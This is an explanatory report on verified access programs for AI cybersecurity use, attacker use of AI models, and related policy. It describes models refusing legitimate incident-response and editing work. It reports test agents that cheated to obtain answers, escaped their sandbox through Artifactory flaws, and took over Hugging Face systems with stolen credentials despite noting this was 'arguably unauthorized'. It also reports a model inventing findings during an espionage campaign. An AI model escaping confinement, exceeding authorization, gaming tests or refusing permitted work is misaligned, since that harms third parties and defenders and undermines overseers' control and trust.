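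## Identity checks and access tiers for security users

An AI developer can find out who is asking for help, even though it can't invite them to attack a stranger's website. In a verified access program, people prove who they are and describe their security work, and the developer loosens its guardrails for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programs, and both changed them substantially between August and December 2026. The programs give professionals much of the help that the public guardrails block, but they do less for people who work alone and almost nothing for beginners.

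### What an identity check accomplishes

Suppose a hospital's security analyst wants help taking apart malware, and the public model keeps refusing. The hospital applies for access, gives its legal details and explains the work. If the developer approves, it attaches the permission to the analyst's account, and its classifiers block fewer of that account's requests. A higher tier may also include a model trained to refuse less. The developer monitors the account for abuse and can withdraw the permission if it finds any. The analyst can't easily start again under another name, because the next application would require the same ID.

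The main reason to check a security user's passport is that people who have shown one have more to lose if they misuse the model. A passport isn't evidence of good intentions, since criminals have them too, or of permission to test a particular system. A verified tester could still attack a neighbor's router, and the developer would have only the tester's promise not to.

Verification also changes how often a classifier is wrong. The hypothetical developer from earlier receives 999,000 legitimate security requests and 1,000 malicious ones. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones. Suppose verified users send 900,000 of the legitimate requests and 100 of the malicious ones.

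| Group | Malicious share | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.01% | 95 | 45,000 | 0.2% |
| Unverified | 0.9% | 855 | 4,950 | 14.7% |

Switching the classifier off for verified users would let through about 474 legitimate requests for each malicious one, a much better ratio than loosening it for everybody. But the remaining unverified users would then look nine times as dangerous as the whole population did, even though their behavior hadn't changed. A developer could cite that figure to justify stricter guardrails for everyone without ID, including curious beginners.

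### Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got similar models. The group started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and Anthropic added 150 organizations in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The partners found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

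The Cyber Verification Program began separately, to give vetted professionals fewer blocks on Anthropic's less powerful models. On October 6, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", so the program matters to nearly anyone who does this work professionally. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms.

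| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Number of users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
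| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

Individuals can get only Defense Access. They need a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and they have to describe their security work. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. From December 15, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant sign-in method.

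Anthropic asks much more of red teams, the people who attack an organization's systems to test them. A company's own red team must document the company's security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalog. A smaller firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Every organization in this tier must also attest that it runs background checks.

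Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organization for Specialized Access. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into this tier without asking them to apply again.

Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, flooding services to knock them offline, wiping out data or devices on a large scale, and causing physical damage in every tier. It also rejects any request with a stated malicious purpose.

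Participants in the program generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and by default Anthropic's staff can review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work, and some organizations will later be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic describes no such option for individuals. The company may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

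An honest organization can still fail to qualify. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

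OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which someone could send to repair a program or to attack one. Because OpenAI couldn't tell the purpose from the wording, it decided to rely on identity and trust. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

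On August 10, OpenAI split access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks. It measured the difference between them with its own set of advanced requests, such as requests to bypass a login or gain greater privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
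| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One request was for a Mac program that could decrypt Chrome's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. A penetration tester might use it to show a client what an intruder could steal, and a thief might use it to take over someone's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. Blue made almost no difference on this test because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The test shows that anyone who needs to write exploits needs Red. Blue may still be useful for incident response and malware analysis, which it is meant for and which the test doesn't cover.

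In August, approved individuals could apply for either tier. By November, OpenAI was accepting only organizations for Red, though a few individuals had access as exceptions. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. OpenAI first gave existing users until September 1 to have a key, then extended the deadline to October 1. Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key registered. Organizations go through a business check instead, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires those using Red to enforce a single company-wide sign-in.

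Blue also does not cover OpenAI's newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for instance, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards, so Blue users have to choose between the newest model and a more cooperative one. According to OpenAI, Blue users who work inside an organization approved for Red get reduced refusals on three more models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The most restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5. Red organizations need separate approval to use it, and by default they can connect their own programs to it only from network addresses they have listed in advance. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and that OpenAI says it reported them all and the owners patched them. OpenAI understandably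 wants to know who is using a model this capable.

### The August 2026 loss of access

On August 19, nine days after the launch of Blue and Red, people began posting on OpenAI's forum that their approved access had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user had used the access for a day and another for more than a month. Several said they got no warning.

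OpenAI said it had fixed a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It called this "our error", apologized, and emailed people asking them to verify their identity again. Several people who tried said the new check rejected them, and some said it locked them out after three attempts. One wrote that support staff had confirmed the original fault but couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. It now lets people try again if the verification process offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

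OpenAI hasn't said what the fault was, and it described the people affected only as a "limited set". Its wording suggests that the faulty process may have approved people who should not have passed, which would explain why correcting it took their access away. That would be a good reason to check them again, but it wouldn't explain why people with previously approved accounts found the new check broken. The forum posts are weak evidence of how common such failures were, because anyone who regained access easily had little reason to post, and few who did post described their work.

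The episode matters most to independent researchers because it affected individual accounts. An organization can call its account team at OpenAI. Someone working alone could lose access while confirming a flaw, with a disclosure deadline approaching, and have no one to contact who could restore it.

### Four people apply

Consider four people who might all ask a model the same question about a vulnerable router.

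| Person | Best access at Anthropic | Best access at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester at a firm | Red Team Access, with separate approval for client work | Red through the firm, but client work needs a partner arrangement |
| Bounty hunter without an employer | Defense Access | Blue |
| Pseudonymous researcher | Defense Access, after showing ID | Blue, after showing ID |
| 16-year-old learner | None, because Claude's users must be adults | The public models |

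The penetration tester gets the most access, but the firm has to do some paperwork. By default, Anthropic's approval covers only an organization's own systems. To test a client's router, the firm must register the work as a managed service, in which its staff use the model and the client sees only finished results that the staff have reviewed. The tester can then get help writing an exploit for the router, but not flooding it with traffic, even if the client wants to know whether it would survive. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak access excludes security services sold to outsiders, and OpenAI directs firms that sell them to a partner program. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that can use the models in their work with customers. A small consultancy may have more trouble getting into the program.

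Anthropic explicitly accepts bounty hunters and counts independent bounty work as internal use, so they need no separate approval. But it puts penetration testing and exploit development in Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. A bounty hunter can ask for help confirming that a flaw is real, but may then be blocked when asking for the working demonstration that bounty programs increasingly want. The trained refusals in OpenAI's Blue tier are likely to cause the same problem.

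The hunter might do better by forming a company. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit in a testing firm's own name as evidence for Red Team Access, so a one-person business with such a credit might qualify if it could meet the other security requirements. The same person could not qualify as an individual, though the difference in risk seems small.

A pseudonymous researcher can use a handle in public but must give the developer their real name. Neither company says it publishes the names of approved users, so a researcher willing to show a passport in private has the same options as the bounty hunter. But Anthropic wants the name on any evidence to match the person it is verifying, so years of good work under a handle may count for little. Someone who can't risk revealing their identity, perhaps because their government punishes security research, gets only the public model. The members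 of the L0pht, who testified before the Senate under their handles, could not have passed either check under those names.

The 16-year-old is shut out of both programs. OpenAI refuses anyone whose ID shows they are under 18. Anthropic's program sets no minimum age, but the company's consumer terms have long required Claude users to be adults, which rules out its public models too. OpenAI's public models can still explain how router logins fail and discuss famous old break-ins. A learner who wants to write an exploit for a practice machine at home will probably be blocked, though, and cannot apply to have the block lifted. Two years is a long wait at that age, and the learner may find a less careful teacher in the meantime.

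### The case for checking identity

The developers' best argument is that the realistic alternatives are worse. If a developer treats everyone alike, it has to choose between refusing professionals and helping criminals. Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said Blue fixed a gap that had left responders at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, unable to use leading models while under attack. The attackers that July were OpenAI's own AI agents, which had escaped from a test.

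Identity checks also make monitoring more useful. An attacker can split a job into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several anonymous accounts, but this is harder when each account needs a different passport. The developer can also examine everything a verified account has done. Extra sign-in security helps too, because a trusted account would be valuable to steal.

Speed is also part of the case, because OpenAI expects attackers to use AI at much greater scale soon and wants defenders to have the strongest models first. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access fits that aim, but its delays for Red Team Access don't. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. This may help hospitals and water companies that couldn't have paid for such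 tools, but it doesn't help hobbyists.

Developers can also loosen a guardrail by limiting the model's output instead of restricting who can use it. Anthropic argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can steer the model. If a product returns only a patch or a list of flaws, the user can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's Claude Security works this way and lets business customers scan code they own with Mythos 5. The same approach could suit learners, who need explanations more than finished attack tools, but so far Anthropic has offered it mainly to companies and open-source projects.

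Goller argued more generally that guardrails in a model were never the real control for defense. An organization still has to limit what an AI agent can reach inside its network. Verifying users doesn't do this, so an approved user whose agent is poorly confined could still cause serious damage by accident.

### What critics object to

Axios ran another story headlined "Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers". The complaint is that two private companies now decide who counts as a legitimate security researcher, at least for anyone who wants the best tools. The companies can refuse people because of where they live, whom they serve or whether they have an employer. They also sell security products, so some of the firms applying for access are potential competitors.

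Nobody is entitled to a company's most dangerous product, and the public would blame the company if a criminal misused it. A government license might be slower and exclude even more people. Researchers can also use open-weight models, though these are some months behind. Still, the companies could do much more to make their decisions fair without lowering their standards. A researcher whom OpenAI rejects may get no explanation and have no one to ask who can reconsider the decision. Scott Moulton at least had a judge explain the ruling to him, though his legal fight over a port scan was ruinously expensive.

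The privacy objection is especially serious in security work because researchers' conversations may describe unfixed flaws. A developer's stored records could become a list of ways into other people's systems, with the researchers' legal names attached. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, described Anthropic's program as offering models without their filters in exchange for closer surveillance. It is right about the surveillance but exaggerates the removal of filters, since some bans remain.

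OpenAI made these worries worse in late October when it told Blue users that from the end of November it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, the company's safety lead, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That addresses the fear of competition if OpenAI keeps its word. Researchers still can't refuse the safety use, though this is probably unavoidable in a program that depends on monitoring.

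### Skill, openness and credentials

The MIT hackers judged people by their hacking and thought degrees and positions were bogus criteria. Verified access partly reverses this. Anthropic opens its higher tiers only to organizations, so individuals can't get in, however skilled they are. Once an applicant has shown that it is an organization, Anthropic also considers skill, and published research and CVE credits can support a red team's application.

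The hackers' rule of judging people by skill wouldn't be enough by itself, because an expert attacker would pass any test of ability. A record of responsible disclosure is better evidence of restraint. Someone who has reported a dozen serious flaws to the companies affected gave up the chance to sell them to criminals, and those companies can confirm the reports. Bug bounties produce this kind of record, and they are open to people without employers. Through Hack the Pentagon, for example, an 18-year-old student tested military websites and was judged on the reports he sent.

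Anthropic already looks at applicants' public bug bounty profiles. It and OpenAI could also let individuals with a long record of accepted reports apply to use their models for exploit work, perhaps limited at first to systems covered by a published bounty. Some would still abuse this access, and a patient criminal could build a good record to get it. But a criminal could also register a company, and registration papers reveal less than a bounty record about how an applicant has handled vulnerabilities in other people's systems.

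## What is different when the tool is an AI model

Anthropic and OpenAI ask for passports and company records before they loosen a model's guardrails. In 1995, anyone could download the network scanner SATAN without providing either, and the wave of break-ins that newspapers feared never came. That history supports looser limits on AI only to the extent that a model resembles a scanner.

### A scanner and a model compared

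In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its programming agent Claude Code to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

| | Port scanner | AI model working as an agent | What the difference argues for |
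|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | The user has to find the flaw and get an exploit | The model can supply both | Tighter limits on finished attacks |
| Autonomy | It lists open ports and stops | It can choose and carry out the next step | Tighter limits on acting against live systems |
| Speed and scale | Fast at one step | Fast at every step | Tighter limits on work against many targets |
| Breadth | One kind of task | Most tasks people do on a computer | Narrower limits |
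| Control after release | Almost none | The host can watch, adjust and withdraw it | Looser limits at the start |

GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group, so its success doesn't show what a novice could do. But it relied mostly on free security-testing programs, and the code it wrote mainly connected them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially attempt attacks on this scale. That is a reason to be careful with working exploits, but a much weaker reason to withhold explanations, because someone who reads an explanation still has to do the work. Unskilled defenders, such as a small clinic with no security staff, also benefit.

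Autonomy is a bigger change. Claude did 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. In one sequence it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and then a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People using a scanner have to decide at each step whether to go further, and many curious people stop. An agent told to "see what you can find" on a network could break into a stranger's computer without the user ever deciding to go that far. Guardrails on agents that act on live systems therefore protect well-meaning users too.

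At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check everything, which slowed it down. However, a 2025 model's mistakes are weak evidence of what current models get wrong. AI also makes defenders faster. The number of targets is one of the few things a developer can often see in a request, and limiting that number would hardly restrict a hobbyist with one router.

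The breadth of what an AI model can do is mostly a reason for narrower limits. Banning a scanner takes away one tool, but a broad guardrail on a model can interfere with work that has nothing to do with hacking. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier reported that Fable 5 refused to edit the essay because of its topic and passed it to a weaker model. GTG-1002 also benefited from this breadth, using Claude to sort stolen data by intelligence value and write up the operation. A developer can't sensibly block sorting and summarizing, so it has to focus on the steps specific to breaking in.

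Finally, Farmer and Venema couldn't see who ran SATAN or take it back. Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002, banned its accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and improved its classifiers. A company that can correct its mistakes can start with looser limits than someone releasing a program that can't be recalled. These measures have limits, because a ban doesn't recover stolen data and criminals can use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

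### Schneier on skill and ability

Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) makes a more general argument about why AI differs from older tools. For most of history, he argues, people who were able to do something difficult had learned the skill. When the L0pht told the Senate in 1998 that its members could take down the internet in 30 minutes, they were partly boasting, but any such attack would have required real skill. Computers then separated ability from skill. "Script kiddies", as experts contemptuously called them, ran attack programs that others had written and that they didn't understand themselves. AI greatly widens the gap, because a model can carry out an attack for someone who gives it only minimal directions.

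Schneier thinks the gap between ability and skill matters because learning a skill also teaches people how to behave. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, but murderous doctors are rare because their long training "also instills a moral and ethical code". People who have the ability without the skill often don't belong to a professional community, so its rules don't bind them.

Schneier nevertheless doubts that guardrails can solve the problem in the long run. He expects people to share small, free models without guardrails, as script kiddies shared programs. Having models report malicious users to the police might gain "a few months at best" before failing for the same reason. Developers also cannot make a model that is good at defense but incapable of attack, because finding a flaw takes the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. He concludes that defenders should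 use AI as much as they can.

Script kiddies broke the link between skill and ability decades ago, as Schneier's own history acknowledges. The people who copied Mirai are one example. AI can be seen as continuing this old trend, which the internet has survived so far. But AI agents can try something else when an attack fails. One of Schneier on Security's readers argued that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, since a defense that stops one of them stops them all. That is a good argument about people who all run the same program, but it works less well for agents that can change their approach.

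Another reader thought the problem was scale and had little to do with skill, because companies have connected huge numbers of badly protected devices to the internet. Mirai fits this view well, since factory passwords made the attack possible. But the view is compatible with Schneier's argument, because badly protected devices are more dangerous when more people can attack them.

A third reader, Winter, explained the scarcity of murderous doctors differently. Medical training takes over a decade, during which students have to control any dangerous impulses, and teachers tend to fail the ones who worry them. Most people who want to do harm will look for something quicker. If Schneier is right, an AI tutor could replace part of what has been lost by teaching the norms of security research along with the techniques. But a tutor that answers in seconds provides neither the delay nor the screening,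 which prevented most of the harm if Winter is right. Both explanations probably matter, and neither Schneier nor his readers offer data on how much each one does.

Training doesn't guarantee restraint. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organizations and took students' personal data from an education company. Two of its members were undergraduates in a school of computer engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. They had the skills and some contact with the profession, but whatever norms they had learned did not stop them. Hackers in the 1980s likewise learned very different rules depending on who taught them.

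### What hackers have done with AI

A 2026 study by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined prompt histories and other files that hackers had accidentally left exposed. It found that the hackers' existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them, and that guardrails had stopped few of them.

Unskilled hackers could get a model to build a tool but had trouble making it work well. One, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model write software to flood targets with traffic and relied on it to fix every fault. A more experienced person, whom Cisco Talos rated a junior-to-intermediate security tester, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website but never got in. But skilled hackers used AI to build effective attack platforms and to find series of previously unknown flaws.

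The most worrying case is in between. A French-speaking hacker used AI to turn public research on a known flaw, React2Shell, into a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. Its target list contained 9,180 computers, and the recovered files held data from 54 of them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* accurately describes this person as a novice-to-intermediate software developer, but Cisco Talos also rated the hacker as intermediate at running intrusions, so this wasn't a beginner. Talos recovered no conversation with the model, so it is hard to say how much of the work the AI did.

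Fifty-four is only 0.6% of the list, but an automated attacker doesn't need a high success rate. In Arora and colleagues' model of an attacker's profit, a low chance of success makes an attack unprofitable only if each attempt costs something, and automation brings that cost close to zero.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about skill. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each for the risk it posed with AI's help. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28), so it accounted for about 8% of the variation.

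The two studies measured different things. Cisco Talos judged what hackers accomplished, while Guru and colleagues combined the hacker's intent, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. These measures can diverge because a novice can get a lot of dangerous help and still fail to use it. The samples also differ. Cisco Talos studied hackers careless enough to expose their files, while Guru and colleagues studied hackers Anthropic had caught and had enough information about to assess.

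The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skill hackers using models during live attacks. Still, only 6.5% of the accounts used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware.

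By September 2026, Anthropic put it more strongly: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." One of its examples is the hacker who used stolen API keys. Working alone, this person took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and even this one doesn't show a complete beginner doing the work of an expert, because the hacker also built a scanner and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress.

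Anthropic reported finding no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos in the period to August. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for only a few months, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed. The report also gives a reason for caution about trusting people based on their bug bounty records. One extortionist claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted.

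### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. To find the limits of their ability, it used models trained to refuse less and ran them without the classifiers that protect its public products. The test computers had no direct internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what went wrong. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. They found flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied the test computers with software, and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. Within two days, agents had used these credentials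 and previously unknown flaws to gain administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers.

One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating in another way. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

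Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, which the providers' guardrails blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

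The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. With AI, they did work in hours that usually takes days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

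People who want tighter limits can point out that the attack came from models whose guardrails OpenAI had deliberately weakened. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its Codex product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI ran these experiments after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked against an unexpected attack. Still, because the ordinary guardrails weren't on, the incident doesn't show that they fail to stop such attacks, though it is good evidence that an agent can do serious harm without a malicious user.

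People who want looser limits can cite the response to the attack. Andrew Ng, who has long championed open models, argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that a closed model had caused the attack, closed models had refused to help, and an open model had provided the help needed. He is right about the refusals. Anthropic's categories treat taking malware apart as benign, so some of the blocks were probably mistakes even by its standards. But Ng reads too much into the attack. The attackers were dangerous partly because they lacked guardrails, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

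Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson. It wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. That advice is sensible for a company that hosts open models, but Cisco Talos noted that most organizations couldn't have switched so quickly. Verified access arranged beforehand would have helped, but OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its program only after the attack.

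SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the attack's speed and autonomy were new, and that familiar precautions such as short-lived credentials still apply. A human intruder might have given up after the first few hundred actions, but the agents took 17,600, most of which failed, according to Forlini.

### Were the June export controls a moral panic?

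A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government had acted against a much smaller danger. Its June 12 order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the bypass Amazon's researchers had found. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions reports that the order was also triggered by concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

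The five features of a moral panic fit this episode unevenly. There was clearly concern, and some of it was reasonable because Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. There was also some hostility. After Anthropic asked a prominent security researcher to help assess Amazon's findings, the administration responded by portraying the researcher as a "radical Democrat". That remark was irrelevant to the model's abilities, just as Dan Farmer's hair was irrelevant to what SATAN could do.

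The reaction also changed quickly. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

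There is a strong case that the order was disproportionate. The weaker models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, so cutting foreigners off from Fable could not have kept them from doing what Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic also says that government testers examined its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the original safeguards were that good, a narrow bypass does not seem to justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

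But there was no consensus. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Its organizer, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". The bug bounty expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's findings and said that the prompts were designed to support defensive work and that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Experts had been more divided about SATAN in 1995.

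The order is therefore better described as an official overreaction than as a moral panic, though even that judgment needs some caution. Much of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product restored, although Moussouris and Stamos support it. The reported worry about Chinese access to Mythos was also separate from Amazon's bypass, and the tests on weaker models don't address it. Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is, as Anthropic acknowledged. Still, a brief pause to examine the evidence would have been easier to defend than an immediate order with no stated reasons.

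### How far open-weight models weaken the case for limits

In his essay on the OpenAI attack, Schneier calls all attempts to control these abilities futile. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that he says rivals the leading American ones. Aisle, a Czech company, had used a smaller model and a better harness, the software that directs a model's work, to reproduce Mythos' results in finding vulnerabilities. Schneier puts any lead American companies have at only a few months. OpenAI also expects open models to have abilities comparable to those of its July agents soon.

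"Futile" is too strong, because it assumes that attackers will switch whenever a hosted model refuses. Some do. Cisco Talos describes a hacker who gave up on a model that kept objecting and finished the job with an uncensored one. But Axios reported that the hackers in the study mostly used closed models, even though less restricted ones were available. They may have done so only because the closed models were convenient and usually helped. Switching is also becoming easier, since companies now rent out computing power for running open models and add no refusals of their own.

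The more attackers switch to another model, the more honest users a developer turns away for each attacker it stops. Suppose 10,000 honest users and 100 attackers ask a hosted model for the same kind of help, and it refuses them all. If no attacker has an alternative, the developer turns away 100 honest users for each attacker it stops. If 80 of the attackers get the help from an open model instead, that number rises to 500. Honest users can switch too, as Hugging Face did, but a beginner may not know how.

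The case for a limit therefore depends on the task. Open models can already explain old flaws and analyze attack logs, so blocking these tasks on a hosted model stops few attackers and mainly hurts defenders and learners. But if a hosted model can find flaws in heavily tested software that no open model can find, limiting access to it denies attackers a capability they can't yet get elsewhere.

Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting depends on what defenders do with it. WannaCry still hit many organizations after two months' notice, and Anthropic said the head start it gave defenders with Mythos had not reduced the risk enough by October. A temporary limit can still be worthwhile if the developer uses the time to get flaws fixed, but the developer should lift it once open models can do the same work.

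## How an AI system could answer curious users

Even a developer that limits only the most dangerous tasks has to decide how its model should respond to the curious people it doesn't block. A teenager who asks how to scan the school's network might go on to work in security or end up in court, but will most likely do neither. Researchers and police have studied what draws young people into computer crime and whether warnings deter them. But they studied police visits, advertisements and on-screen warnings, so their results can only suggest how an AI model should answer.

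### What draws young people in

The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organized crime in Britain, drew on interviews with offenders and earlier research for *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017). Dissent's *Young cyber criminals motivated by peer respect and accomplishment* (2017), a repost of the NCA's press release, gives the average age of suspects in the agency's 2015 cybercrime investigations as 17, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime. Some suspects had started on websites about cheating in games or modifying them, then moved to criminal hacking forums.

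Few of the young offenders interviewed by the NCA were mainly after money. BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* quotes one who had run "booter" sites, which knock people offline for a fee: "I was driven by my curiosity". Another told officers that hacking had made him popular. A third, who had sold attack tools, said a warning from the police would have made him stop. The NCA acknowledged that it had interviewed relatively few people. It also interviewed only people the police had found, and an offender talking to officers has some reason to say that a warning would have been enough.

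The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) gives a better idea of how often small offenses lead to more serious ones. Of 67 young people involved in flooding attacks, eight (12%) went on to more serious computer crimes. Many of those who broke into networks were getting around school or parental controls, or using their school to test their skills. Teachers and local police tended to refer these intruders, who were more skilled, while the NCA's own investigations mostly found customers of booter sites.

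The report's summary says that most young offenders who hire attacks for gaming don't know they are breaking the law, but a later passage says that a minority don't know. This matters because explaining the law can only inform people who don't already know it.

### What happened after the police stepped in

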